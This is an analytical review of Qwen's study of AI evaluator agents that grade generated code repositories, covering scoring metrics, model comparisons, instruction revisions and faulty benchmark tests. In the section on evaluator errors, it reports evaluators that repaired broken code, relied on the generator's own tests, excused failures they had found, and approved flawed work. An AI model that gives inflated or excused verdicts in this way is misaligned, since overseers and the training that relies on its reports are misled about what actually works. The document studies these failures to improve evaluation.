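For each of the 104 tasks, the Qwen team collected repositories generated by a range of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, GLM 5, and models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Moonshot. The team ran the original tests on each repository to get a unit-test score, then kept up to four repositories per task with scores as far apart as possible. It then compared evaluators' scores for these repositories with the unit-test scores.

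Choosing repositories for variety makes the test more informative but also easier than real use. An evaluator that can distinguish a repository that passes 80 per cent of its tests from one that passes 10 per cent may struggle to distinguish two that pass 62 and 59 per cent. In training, all the candidates for a task usually come from one generator, so similar pass rates are likely to be common.

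The mixture of generators may also help evaluators that recognise a generator's style. If Opus 4.6 wrote the best repository for 60 per cent of the tasks, for example, an evaluator that recognised its style and always preferred it would pick the best repository 60 per cent of the time without testing anything. A breakdown by generator would show how much of an evaluator's accuracy comes from such cues, which are useless when one generator writes every candidate.

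Copied libraries could inflate the results too. The team mentions disabling the network for its fine-tuned models, but not for the repositories that the evaluators scored. If a few of those repositories were copies of the originals, they would score near 100 per cent on the unit tests, and the evaluators might easily spot a polished human-written library among generated ones.

The comparison of evaluator models uses fewer than 390 scored repositories because it excludes runs that ended without a readable report. If such runs are more common on large repositories, the comparison omits some of the hardest cases.

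### Six ways to measure accuracy

The team uses several measures because training can use an evaluator's scores in several ways. A small example shows how they differ. Suppose four generators each write the duration library, with these results:

| Repository | Unit-test score | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 8 |
| B | 0.55 | 9 |
| C | 0.40 | 6 |
| D | 0.10 | 6 |

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the repository with the highest evaluation score also has the highest unit-test score. N is the number of candidates, here four. If the evaluator scores repository B highest but repository A passes the most tests, the task counts as a miss. Random picks would be right 25 per cent of the time with four candidates, and more often with fewer.

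Regret is the cost of the pick in unit-test score:

Regret = (best unit-test score available) − (unit-test score of the evaluator's pick).

Here the regret is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. A correct pick has a regret of 0, and the team averages regret over all tasks. Unlike best-of-N accuracy, which scores every wrong pick as 0, regret measures how bad the pick was. If the evaluator had picked D, accuracy would still be 0, but regret would be 0.70.

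Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well the evaluator ranks all the candidates, not only the best one. It considers every pair of repositories with different unit-test scores. A pair is concordant if the evaluator ranks the two in the same order as the tests do, and discordant if it reverses them. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs considered).

A pair with equal evaluation scores adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Of the six pairs in the example, the evaluator reverses A and B, ties C and D, and ranks the other four correctly, so τ = (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. A perfect ranking gives 1, and an evaluator that gives every repository the same score gets 0. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so reversing 0.80 and 0.79 lowers τ as much as reversing 0.80 and 0.10.

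Pearson correlation (r) does take size into account. For unit-test scores x and evaluation scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson correlation (r) is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman correlation (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures whether the two rise together, even if not along a straight line. In the example, r is 0.71 and ρ is 0.74. Neither is very reliable with only four points, so the team calculates them separately for each task and averages over all tasks.

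The threshold-conditioned score is the average unit-test score of all repositories whose evaluation score is at least some threshold θ. At θ = 8, only A and B qualify, and their average is (0.80 + 0.55)/2 = 0.675, compared with 0.4625 for all four repositories. With a good evaluator, a higher threshold should give a higher average, but in this example raising θ to 9 leaves only B and lowers the average to 0.55.

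This last measure pools repositories from all tasks, while the two correlations do not. Suppose an evaluator can tell easy specifications from hard ones but can't tell good repositories from bad ones. If it gives high marks to everything written for an easy specification, the repositories above the threshold will have high unit-test scores on average, because generators do better on easy tasks. But its ranking within each task will be uninformative. An evaluator can therefore have a good threshold-conditioned score and still rank repositories poorly, and the order of the evaluator models does change between the threshold-conditioned score and the correlations.

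### Four models as evaluators

The Qwen team tried five versions of the instructions, then gave the fourth to four models and compared their scores with the hidden test results. Regret uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the unit-test score, and both correlation columns are for the overall evaluation score.

| Evaluator model | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Average regret | Kendall's τ | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
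|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4 | 0.052 | 0.579 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3 | 0.054 | 0.553 | 0.675 | 0.636 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6 | 0.080 | 0.493 | 0.596 | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.549 | 0.493 |

All four evaluators do much better than chance, and they rank in the same order on all five measures. The best evaluator still picks the wrong repository on about three tasks in ten. These figures are lower than the 90 per cent agreement that some judges reach on individual requirements, but choosing the best of several partly working libraries is harder than deciding whether one feature works.

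Opus 4.7's average regret of 0.052 includes the tasks on which it picked correctly and regret was 0. Dividing by the share of wrong picks gives 0.052/0.296, or about 0.18. So when Opus 4.7 picks the wrong repository, that repository passes on average 18 percentage points fewer tests than the best one. The same calculation gives about 17 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 21 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The stronger evaluators pick the wrong repository less often, but when they do, the average loss is only slightly smaller, if at all.

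Opus 4.7's Kendall's tau of 0.579 means that the share of repository pairs it ranks correctly exceeds the share it reverses by 57.9 percentage points. If it never gave two repositories the same mark, it would rank 79 per cent of pairs correctly and reverse 21 per cent. Ties make both shares smaller. Reinforcement learning rewards one attempt over another, so every reversed pair would push the generator in the wrong direction.

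The 3.1-point gap in accuracy between the top two models amounts to about three of the 104 tasks, which is too small to be strong evidence that one is more accurate. Sampling error alone gives an accuracy of 70 per cent a margin of roughly 9 points either way, though comparing evaluators on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them. The 16-point gap between Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is much more likely to be real.

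Results also vary when the same model scores the same repositories again. The Qwen team reports that Opus 4.7 was the most stable of the four, while the accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points in either direction. In some runs it matched Opus 4.7. A developer who tried each model once could easily have concluded that they were equally good, or that the gap was much wider than it is.

The paper also seems to contain an unplanned repeat of one test. The team developed its instructions with a model it calls Qwen-Plus, citing the announcement of Qwen 3.6 Plus. With the fourth version of the instructions, that model's accuracy was 67.4 per cent. In the comparison of the four models, Qwen 3.6 Plus had the same instructions and an accuracy of 62.6 per cent. Kendall's tau was 0.473 in the first test and 0.493 in the second, while Pearson's r was 0.598 and then 0.596. The two tests may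 not have covered exactly the same repositories, since a different number of runs failed to produce a report. If the model was the same, the correlations are more repeatable than best-of-N accuracy. This is to be expected, because a one-point change in a leading repository's mark barely affects a correlation but can turn a correct pick into a wrong one.

Scoring each repository several times and averaging the scores can reduce an evaluator's random errors, but it costs several times as much. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur in every run, such as never testing whether the package installs.

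An NL2Repo-Bench specification describes every public function in detail, so an evaluator can take much of its checklist directly from the text. A user's own request for software is often a page or less, which would leave the evaluator to decide what the software should do. These accuracy figures also don't measure how well evaluators make that decision.

### Is the overall score better than the checklist?

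The Qwen team relies mainly on the overall score because, according to *The Verification Horizon*, its correlation with the unit tests is "consistently higher" than the checklist pass rate's. The paper also uses the sign for "much greater than" (≫), but its figures don't support a claim that strong.

With the first three versions of the instructions, the checklist pass rate had a higher correlation than the overall score. Pearson's r was 0.503 for the pass rate and 0.489 for the overall score in the first version, 0.623 and 0.525 in the second, and 0.599 and 0.556 in the third. The overall score had the higher correlation in the last two versions, where the pass rate reached 0.562 and the overall score 0.598 in the fourth, and 0.516 and 0.541 in the fifth. Spearman's ρ shows the same reversal. The pass rate's 0.623 in the second version was the highest Pearson correlation that the team obtained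 from Qwen-Plus.

The comparison of the four evaluator models is more favourable to the claim, but it uses only the fourth version of the instructions.

| Evaluator model | Pearson r, overall score | Pearson r, pass rate | Spearman ρ, overall score | Spearman ρ, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.659 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.675 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.558 |
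| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.493 | 0.461 |

The overall score has a higher correlation than the pass rate for every model on both measures, which is some evidence of a real advantage under these instructions. The advantage is modest, ranging from 0.012 to 0.047 for Pearson's r and from 0.008 to 0.074 for Spearman's ρ. For comparison, the pass rate's Pearson correlation changed by 0.022 and its Spearman correlation by 0.029 in an apparent repeat with Qwen 3.6 Plus and the same instructions. The largest gap on either measure is about 0.10, under the second version of the instructions, where the pass rate has the higher correlation.

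The order may well depend on the evaluator's instructions. For example, instructions that produce a careful, detailed checklist could improve the pass rate more than the overall score. The order reversed with the fourth version, and the only problem the team describes tackling in that version is that the evaluator read far more of the code than it needed to. The team doesn't explain why fixing this would favour the overall score, and run-to-run variation may account for part of the reversal.

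Best-of-N accuracy and regret would be more direct evidence of which of the two scores picks better repositories, but the Qwen team reports them only for the overall score. The pass rate would probably produce more ties on a short checklist, because ten items allow only eleven possible results. The overall score has much the same problem if the evaluator gives whole marks out of 10.

Based on these figures, a developer who chose the pass rate because it is easier to audit would lose little accuracy with the fourth version of the instructions and would have gained some with the second. Neither score is accurate enough to trust on a single repository. Even for Opus 4.7, whose correlation is 0.708, a straight-line fit to the marks would account for only about half of the variation in unit-test scores within a typical task.

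## Evaluator errors and over-detailed instructions

Some of an evaluator's mistakes are random, and others recur because of how it works. *The Verification Horizon* describes the recurring ones and the Qwen team's attempts to remove them by rewriting the evaluator's instructions. The team began with the basic workflow of checklist, code review and report, and added a correction each time it found a new kind of mistake, until it had five numbered versions. Qwen-Plus was the evaluator throughout, and the repositories came from NL2Repo-Bench tasks.

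| Version | What the team added | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | Average regret | Kendall's τ | Pearson r, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and run tests | 57.9 | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.489 |
| 2 | Test the whole program | 63.9 | 0.088 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| 3 | Don't repair or defend the code | 62.4 | 0.081 | 0.440 | 0.556 |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4 | 0.089 | 0.473 | 0.598 |
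| 5 | Longer prohibitions and more procedure | 59.6 | 0.098 | 0.471 | 0.541 |

Lower is better for regret, and higher is better for everything else. The paper does not include figures for the starting workflow, the five versions themselves, or counts of how often each mistake occurred.

### Reading code without running it

Under the starting workflow, the evaluator often read the source code without running anything. When it did write tests, they were often too few or too simple to expose real bugs. As a result, faulty code could pass if it looked right.

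Suppose the duration library splits "1h 30m" into two parts, looks up each unit in a table, multiplies, and adds the results. An evaluator reading the code sees 3,600 seconds for an hour and 60 for a minute, and passes the item. But the table lists minutes as "min", so "m" causes a crash. Running the example from the specification would reveal this, but a test that tried only "2h" would miss it.

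Version 1 required the evaluator to write and run tests. The paper doesn't show how much this helped, because there is no earlier row to compare it with. Other work suggests that checking what software did is more accurate than inferring it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of scoring 120 tasks that agents carried out in desktop software. A program that read the application's final state agreed with human annotators on 113 tasks, while a model judge that worked from the agent's record of its actions agreed on 95. The judge missed small mistakes, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But developers wrote those checking programs in advance for known tasks, whereas an evaluator agent must invent its own tests.

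Running code can also be cheaper than reasoning about it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), checking generated code for security flaws with GPT-5.2 cost $1.227 per example by judging the source code and $0.085 with a verifier that ran the code. The source-only judge read less text than one that judged every execution record, but it produced 2.3 to 5.3 times as much output.

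### Testing functions but never the whole program

The Qwen team found that most of its evaluator's tests checked one function at a time, so repositories with import errors, conflicting dependencies or clashing names could still get high scores.

For example, the duration library might need one version of a third-party package, while its command-line tool needs an incompatible version. The evaluator sets up a separate environment for each, and both work, but a user who follows the installation instructions can't install them together.

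Such faults are common, as the import failures in *NL2Repo-Bench* showed. An Anthropic engineer describes another case, in which an agent built a program for making video games. The characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game.

In version 2, the evaluator was told to test the program from end to end. Accuracy rose from 57.9 to 63.9 per cent and τ from 0.379 to 0.420. The pass rate's correlation with the unit tests rose more than the overall score's did, perhaps because a failed import now counted against every item that depended on it. Average regret hardly changed.

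Developers can also build this check into the evaluation, so that it doesn't depend on a model running the whole program on its own initiative. The judge in *SWE-Cycle* (2026) tests the environment first, and if the set-up fails, it gives zero for every later score that depends on running the code. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) starts a fresh container, runs the generated program from its entry point and compares the output outside the container.

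### Repairing, borrowing and excusing

The Qwen team uses the term role confusion for three habits that blur the line between evaluator and generator.

Sometimes the evaluator repaired the code before scoring it. Suppose the duration library lacks one import line and the evaluator adds it so that the tests will run. All the tests pass and the library gets a 9, which is the right score for the repaired library but too high for the broken one the generator delivered.

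The evaluator sometimes ran the tests already in the repository instead of writing its own. If the generator had misread "1h 30m" as 130 minutes, its tests would probably expect 7,800 seconds, and the library would pass them. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) raises the same concern about tests written by coding agents.

The evaluator also passed items that had failed its own tests. For example, the specification might require an error on invalid input, while the library returns zero. The evaluator's test fails, but it then reasons that returning zero is a sensible alternative and passes the item. The Anthropic engineer saw much the same thing when using Claude as the evaluator. It found real problems, decided they didn't matter, and approved the work. The engineer read its logs and revised its instructions over several rounds, which brought its judgements closer to the engineer's own.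 This is one developer's account, without measurements, but it shows that the problem is not limited to Qwen's models.

Version 3 included instructions for the evaluator to avoid all three habits. Accuracy fell from 63.9 to 62.4 per cent, a difference of one or two tasks. Regret dropped from 0.088 to 0.081, the lowest of any version, and τ rose from 0.420 to 0.440.

Developers could also prevent some of these errors without relying on instructions. They could give the evaluator a read-only copy of the repository, which would prevent repairs, and remove the generator's tests from it. Excuses are harder to block because the evaluator has to interpret the specification to judge anything.

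### Why these errors inflate scores

Faults in code usually show up through a failure, such as a crash or a wrong answer. An evaluator that doesn't run the code, or runs only parts of it, may never trigger that failure. One that repairs the code prevents the failure, and one that makes excuses for the code disregards it. These errors can let broken features pass, but they don't help working features in the same way, since those would have passed anyway.

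The paper gives the number of repositories at or above each evaluation score, but not the average evaluation score for each version. Each cell in the table below shows those repositories' average unit-test score, with the number of repositories in brackets.

| Version | Score of 7 or more | 8 or more | 9 or more | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 (134) | 0.603 (72) | 0.725 (30) | 0.729 (4) |
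| 2 | 0.581 (156) | 0.598 (70) | 0.646 (28) | 0.471 (2) |
| 3 | 0.588 (120) | 0.620 (46) | 0.608 (13) | 0.684 (1) |
| 4 | 0.566 (140) | 0.625 (68) | 0.624 (22) | 0.544 (5) |
| 5 | 0.566 (122) | 0.595 (59) | 0.635 (27) | 0.741 (6) |

After the team corrected role confusion in version 3, the number of repositories scoring 8 or more fell from 70 to 46, as one would expect if repairs and excuses had inflated the scores. The end-to-end tests in version 2 had no such effect. The number scoring 8 or more barely changed, and the number scoring 7 or more rose from 134 to 156. These counts are only rough evidence because the number of runs without a readable report also varied between versions.

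Model judges can also be harsher than human experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three model judges with experts on whether outputs met items in a rubric. The judges agreed with 89 to 98 per cent of the experts' decisions that an output failed an item, but with only 22 to 49 per cent of their decisions that an output met one. So the inflation described by the Qwen team probably comes from how its evaluator gathered and handled evidence, and a different evaluator could be too harsh.

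Adding one point to every score would leave an evaluator's ranking of repositories unchanged, but uneven inflation can distort it. If the evaluator repairs code before scoring it, a sound library might get the same 8 it would have got without repairs, while a library that won't import rises from 1 to 8 and ties with it.

A generator can benefit from the evaluator's repairs even if it has no information about the evaluator. Suppose it writes 100 repositories and 20 of them don't import properly. The evaluator accepts the 80 that do, along with 10 of the broken ones because it repairs some code. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then uses 90 repositories, 11 per cent of them broken. This is better than the 20 per cent without filtering, but the generator is still trained on the broken ones as if they were good.

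Training does more harm when a bad practice raises the score. Suppose one repository passes all three of its trivial tests, while another passes 37 of its 40 demanding tests. An evaluator that relies on the repository's own tests may prefer the first. Training on its scores would make trivial tests more common, even without deliberate exploitation by the generator. Similarly, an evaluator that accepts excuses for missing features would favour documentation that presents them as design choices.

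### Reading too much code

Version 4 addresses a mistake that does not necessarily favour the generator. The evaluator tended to read large parts of the codebase when it needed only the entry points and the signatures of the public functions (their names, inputs and outputs). Everything it reads takes up space in its context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The Qwen team thinks the unneeded code diluted the evaluator's attention to the relevant code.

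For example, the duration library might have 60 files, most of them translations of unit names into other languages. After reading them all, an evaluator may no longer apply the requirement that negative durations raise an error, and give too high a score. Or it may miss the file that handles negative durations, and give too low a score.

In version 4, the evaluator was told to read selectively. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 67.4 per cent, τ from 0.440 to 0.473 and the overall score's Pearson correlation from 0.556 to 0.598. But the pass rate's correlation fell, and average regret rose from 0.081 to 0.089. The evaluator chose the wrong repository less often, but its wrong choices were worse, losing about 27 percentage points of unit-test score on average, compared with 22 under version 3. Version 4's average regret was also slightly higher than version 1's, so the corrections brought no overall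 improvement on that measure.

Judges tend to be less accurate on long material. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models decide whether an output met a single requirement. The outputs were either research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,400. All but the weakest model did worse on the coding records. Claude Opus 4.7's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, fell from 91.7 to 85.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small model, fell from 89.3 to 70.8. The human annotators' accuracy also fell, from 94.5 to 90.5 per cent, so the coding questions were probably harder in ways other than length.

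### Does version 5 show that detail does harm?

Version 5 added exhaustive lists of prohibited commands and more procedural rules, and best-of-N accuracy fell from 67.4 to 59.6 per cent. The Qwen team calls this over-specification. It argues that moderately detailed rules help a weaker model carry out the workflow, but that it cannot follow overly prescriptive ones coherently. If so, the best level of detail depends on the evaluator model.

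This is plausible, but the fall in accuracy is weak evidence for it. For an accuracy p measured on n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance, is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

With 104 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points for version 4 and 4.8 for version 5. If the two results came from separate sets of tasks, the difference of 7.8 points would have a standard error of about 6.7 points. Two equally good versions would then differ by at least 7.8 points about a quarter of the time.

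Both versions drew on the same set of tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty, but they may not have covered exactly the same ones. No whole number of correct picks out of 104 gives 57.9, 63.9, 62.4 or 67.4 per cent. The team probably left out tasks with missing reports, and those tasks could differ between versions.

The team also chose version 4 because it did best on these tasks, so its result probably includes some luck. The five versions average 62.2 per cent, and the apparent repeat of version 4 described earlier scored close to that, at 62.6 per cent. If all five versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest would typically score 5 or 6 points above the average, and version 4 scored 5.2 above it. Chance differences would be smaller than this because the versions were tested on the same tasks, so we can't conclude that the versions were equal, but the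 accuracy figures are only weak evidence of a difference between them.

The repeat also produced much higher scores, with 133 repositories getting an 8 or more, compared with 68 in the first test. More readable reports can't fully explain the increase, because they would have raised the counts by about the same proportion at every level. The number with 7 or more grew 1.6 times, while the number with 9 or more tripled and the number with 10 quadrupled. Either the evaluator had become more generous or the mix of repositories had changed, and either way a fixed passing mark no longer meant the same thing.

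Kendall's τ fell only from 0.473 to 0.471, which does not support the claim that version 5 was worse. Accuracy can fall with little change in τ. For example, if each task had four repositories and the evaluator reversed the top two in eight tasks, τ would fall by about 0.026.

The correlations are better evidence that version 5 did some harm. Pearson's r for the overall score fell from 0.598 to 0.541, whereas it had changed by only 0.002 in the apparent repeat of version 4. For the pass rate, it fell by 0.046, about twice the change in the repeat. However, there was only one repeat, and all these figures come from the same evaluation runs, so they are not independent evidence. Version 5 was probably somewhat worse on these tasks, but by an uncertain amount.

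The paper also claims that version 4 filtered best at cutoffs of both 8 and 9. At 8 and above, its average unit-test score was 0.625, barely ahead of version 3's 0.620. But at 9 and above, its average of 0.624 ranked fourth of the five versions, well behind version 1's 0.725 over 30 repositories.

Even if version 5 was worse, the amount of detail may not be the reason. A prohibited command might have been useful for testing, or the extra procedure might have left less room for exploring the code. Version 5 introduced both changes at once, so the results can't separate their effects. The Anthropic engineer had a similar problem when simplifying a system of agents. After a drastic cut, the engineer found it hard to tell which parts had mattered and went back to removing one component at a time.

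### What a better comparison would have to show

A better comparison would give both versions the same repositories and compare their results task by task. Version 4's lead of 7.8 points amounts to about eight tasks, and its statistical significance depends on how often only one version picked the best repository. An eight-task lead could come from 12 such tasks, with version 4 right on 10, or from 32, with version 4 right on 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time in the first case and about 20 per cent in the second.

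Each version would also need several runs. To show that the extra detail caused the fall, the difference between versions would have to exceed the usual variation between runs of the same version, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. It would also have to hold on tasks that the team hadn't used to write the instructions. Runs without a readable report should count as failures, because excluding them might favour a version that fails to produce one on hard repositories.

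Such a comparison could also test the Qwen team's explanation. If version 5 fails because it is too demanding for a weak model, a stronger model should lose less accuracy, or even gain some. But the team ran Claude Opus 4.7 only with version 4.

A control with equally long additions, chosen differently, would help separate the effect of length from that of content. Han and Kim (2026) used such a control for judges of text in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They rewrote the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and, for comparison, the same number of other clauses in the same way. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and scored the same items under every version of the rubric.

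On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree with one another more, raising Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) by 0.069. The control edits produced little of that gain. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change. An evaluator could likewise become more consistent under new instructions while making the same mistakes every time, so the results of repeated runs need to be checked against an outside standard such as hidden tests.

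Han and Kim made 129,770 requests to their judges for about $237. Judging a repository takes much more work than judging a news summary. Comparing two versions five times on 360 repositories would take 3,600 evaluations, each requiring an agent to explore the code and run tests.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors in choosing criteria from errors in judging whether they are met. Giving the evaluator the same ready-made checklist under versions 4 and 5 of the instructions would help show which kind version 5 had increased. If the evaluator still did worse with version 5, the problem would be in how it checked the items or reached its overall score. If the gap disappeared, version 5 had probably led it to write a worse checklist.

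### How detailed should instructions be?

The best evidence on this question comes from judging text rather than code, and it suggests that the effect of added detail depends on the kind of detail. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested changes to rubrics for grading essays and instruction-following. Adding representative examples or context tended to increase agreement between model judges and human raters, while making the criteria more complex tended to reduce it. Simpler prompts did not reliably improve agreement.

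The effect also depended on the model. For word choice in answers to one essay question, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters from a τ of 0.452 to 0.554, but lowered that of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B from 0.547 to 0.507. Peng and colleagues also found that models weaker at checking requirements were more sensitive to prompt changes. Both results fit the Qwen team's view that instructions have to suit the evaluator, though neither involved long lists of prohibitions.

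Telling a judge to be strict is different from giving it more steps to follow. The Qwen team compared default and strict instructions on 671 web page tasks, using pages from eight generators. The strict instructions lowered the scores and spread them out, but the generators stayed in the same order. Each generator's rank depended on hundreds of pages, so errors on individual pages could cancel out, but an evaluator choosing among four repositories can't average out its errors this way.

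Detailed rubrics can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cites studies suggesting that judges may agree with humans more when the rubric doesn't describe every score. Salamandra's developers described each score anyway so they would know what a judge's scores meant. They found that even experts struggled to apply five levels to some criteria, so they scored those yes or no instead.

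Judges can be highly repeatable when they are given the criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two prompts on more than 3,400 pairs of responses and expert-written criteria, and its own prompt generally agreed better with human graders than the older one. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, eight repeated runs gave the same verdict on 97.2 per cent of criteria. An evaluator agent also has to choose what to check, which may be why its scores for whole repositories vary more.

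Developers can therefore move some of the detail out of the instructions, so that the evaluator has fewer rules to follow. If the evaluator works on a read-only copy, it doesn't need a rule against repairing the code, and an automatic installation test can replace a reminder to try the whole program. In the study of company codebases described earlier, a judge's verdicts were closer to the experts' when it followed a fixed process instead of searching freely, even though the definition of success was equally detailed in both cases.

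## Tests and checklists that demand more than the specification

Tests and checklists can also be over-specified, meaning they require something that isn't in the specification. Suppose the specification for the duration library requires only that invalid input raise an error. A hidden test that requires the exact message "Invalid duration" will fail a library whose message is "Cannot read this duration", even though that library meets the specification. An evaluator agent makes the same mistake if it adds "has a command-line tool" to its checklist and marks the library down for lacking one.

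Tests that demand more than the specification produce false negatives, in which correct work fails. The same test suite can also produce false positives where its tests demand too little.

### Too strict and too loose

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls a test narrow if it requires a particular implementation, and wide if it checks functionality that the task description leaves out. An example of narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, where the task is to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution without that function fails on import. An example of wide tests is a SymPy task that describes a single missing root in a function that solves modular equations, but whose tests come from a change that fixed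 three separate issues. Models often fix the described issue and fail the tests for the other two.

*The Verification Horizon* gives more extreme examples. One instruction reads, in full, "do-while loop". Its tests also check a bitwise AND operator, which combines two numbers bit by bit, and a related assignment operator, so code that only implements a do-while loop correctly would fail. Another instruction asks in five words for code to delete a dataset. Its test requires an output message with a typo, so code that spells the message correctly would fail.

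Tests that are too loose can be just as far from the instruction. In one task from the plasma physics library PlasmaPy, the package won't import unless an optional dependency is installed. The tests check unrelated physics calculations, so the result doesn't show whether a patch fixed the problem. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes a subtler case, an issue about the default sort order of a Django model. The tests use only the default order, so they pass a patch that mishandles an explicitly set order.

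Loose tests are common enough to affect published scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20 per cent of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions.

Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that it is too loose. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too loose, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it meets a specification written in ordinary language.

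### A judge for the tasks themselves

The Qwen team built an agentic quality judge to make this decision for its training tasks, which come from GitHub pull requests. The judge rates the task, not solutions to it. It receives the instruction, a working copy of the repository, the test script and, in some versions, the developers' fix (the reference patch). It can open files and run commands.

The judge rates instruction clarity from 0 (well defined) to 3 (nearly impossible to understand without more information). It assesses instruction–test alignment by whether the tests match the instruction, are stricter or are more lenient. An overall label combines the two judgements.

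The team compared the judge's ratings with human annotations. The paper's labels suggest that precision is the share of tasks the judge called clear (or aligned) that the annotators also called clear (or aligned), and that recall is the share of the annotators' clear (or aligned) tasks that the judge identified. Each version takes a majority vote over several runs.

| Version of the judge | Clarity, precision (%) | Clarity, recall (%) | Alignment, precision (%) | Alignment, recall (%) |
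|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5 | 92.2 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 100.0 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| The same, with the reference patch | 100.0 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 87.2 |

Clarity is easier to judge than alignment because the evidence is mostly in the instruction and the repository. To judge alignment, the agent must also work out from the source code what the tests exercise, and a mismatch may be as small as a single expected string. Even the most precise version was wrong about more than a fifth of the tasks it called aligned.

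The reference patch shows the judge one correct solution, which makes it easier to see what the tests are for. It raised recall on alignment by 8.5 points and lowered precision by 2.8. All the recall figures for alignment fit whole numbers out of 47, so the benchmark probably contains only 47 aligned tasks. If so, the gain is small, because the patch helped the judge recognise 41 of them instead of 37, but the judge also accepted 13 misaligned tasks instead of 10.

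A judge that has seen the developers' solution may also accept their arbitrary choices as natural. Aggarwal and Hu withheld the reference patch from their judges partly for this reason. When they added it as an experiment, 5 of 138 verdicts changed, compared with 6 when they reran the same prompt.

The Qwen team used its judge to filter training tasks. Tasks that an internal Qwen model never solved were much more often of poor quality than tasks it usually solved. A task that the model never solves may therefore be unfair rather than difficult, and it uses computing time without teaching the model anything. A Qwen-Turbo model trained with reinforcement learning on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This is evidence that filtering helps, but these benchmarks also have faulty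 tests.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified also has these faults, even though engineers had screened its 500 tasks for them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these 138 problems: narrow tests in 35.5 per cent, wide tests in 18.8 per cent and other faults in 5.1 per cent.

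The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4 per cent of the 138 it examined but only 16.4 per cent of all 500 if the rest are sound. Over-strict tests should be most common among problems that a strong model keeps failing, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower, but the audit didn't measure it. The sample was also poorly suited to finding loose tests, because a model tends to pass them, which keeps those problems out of the sample. Nor does the audit show that o3 solved the 82 problems correctly, since a solution can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

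OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the process. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then explored each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers on each flagged task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

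Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. If the filter missed faults among them, the true share is higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis before settling on a label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

"Broken" includes tests that are too loose, so the estimate doesn't measure how many correct solutions the tests reject. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 per cent.

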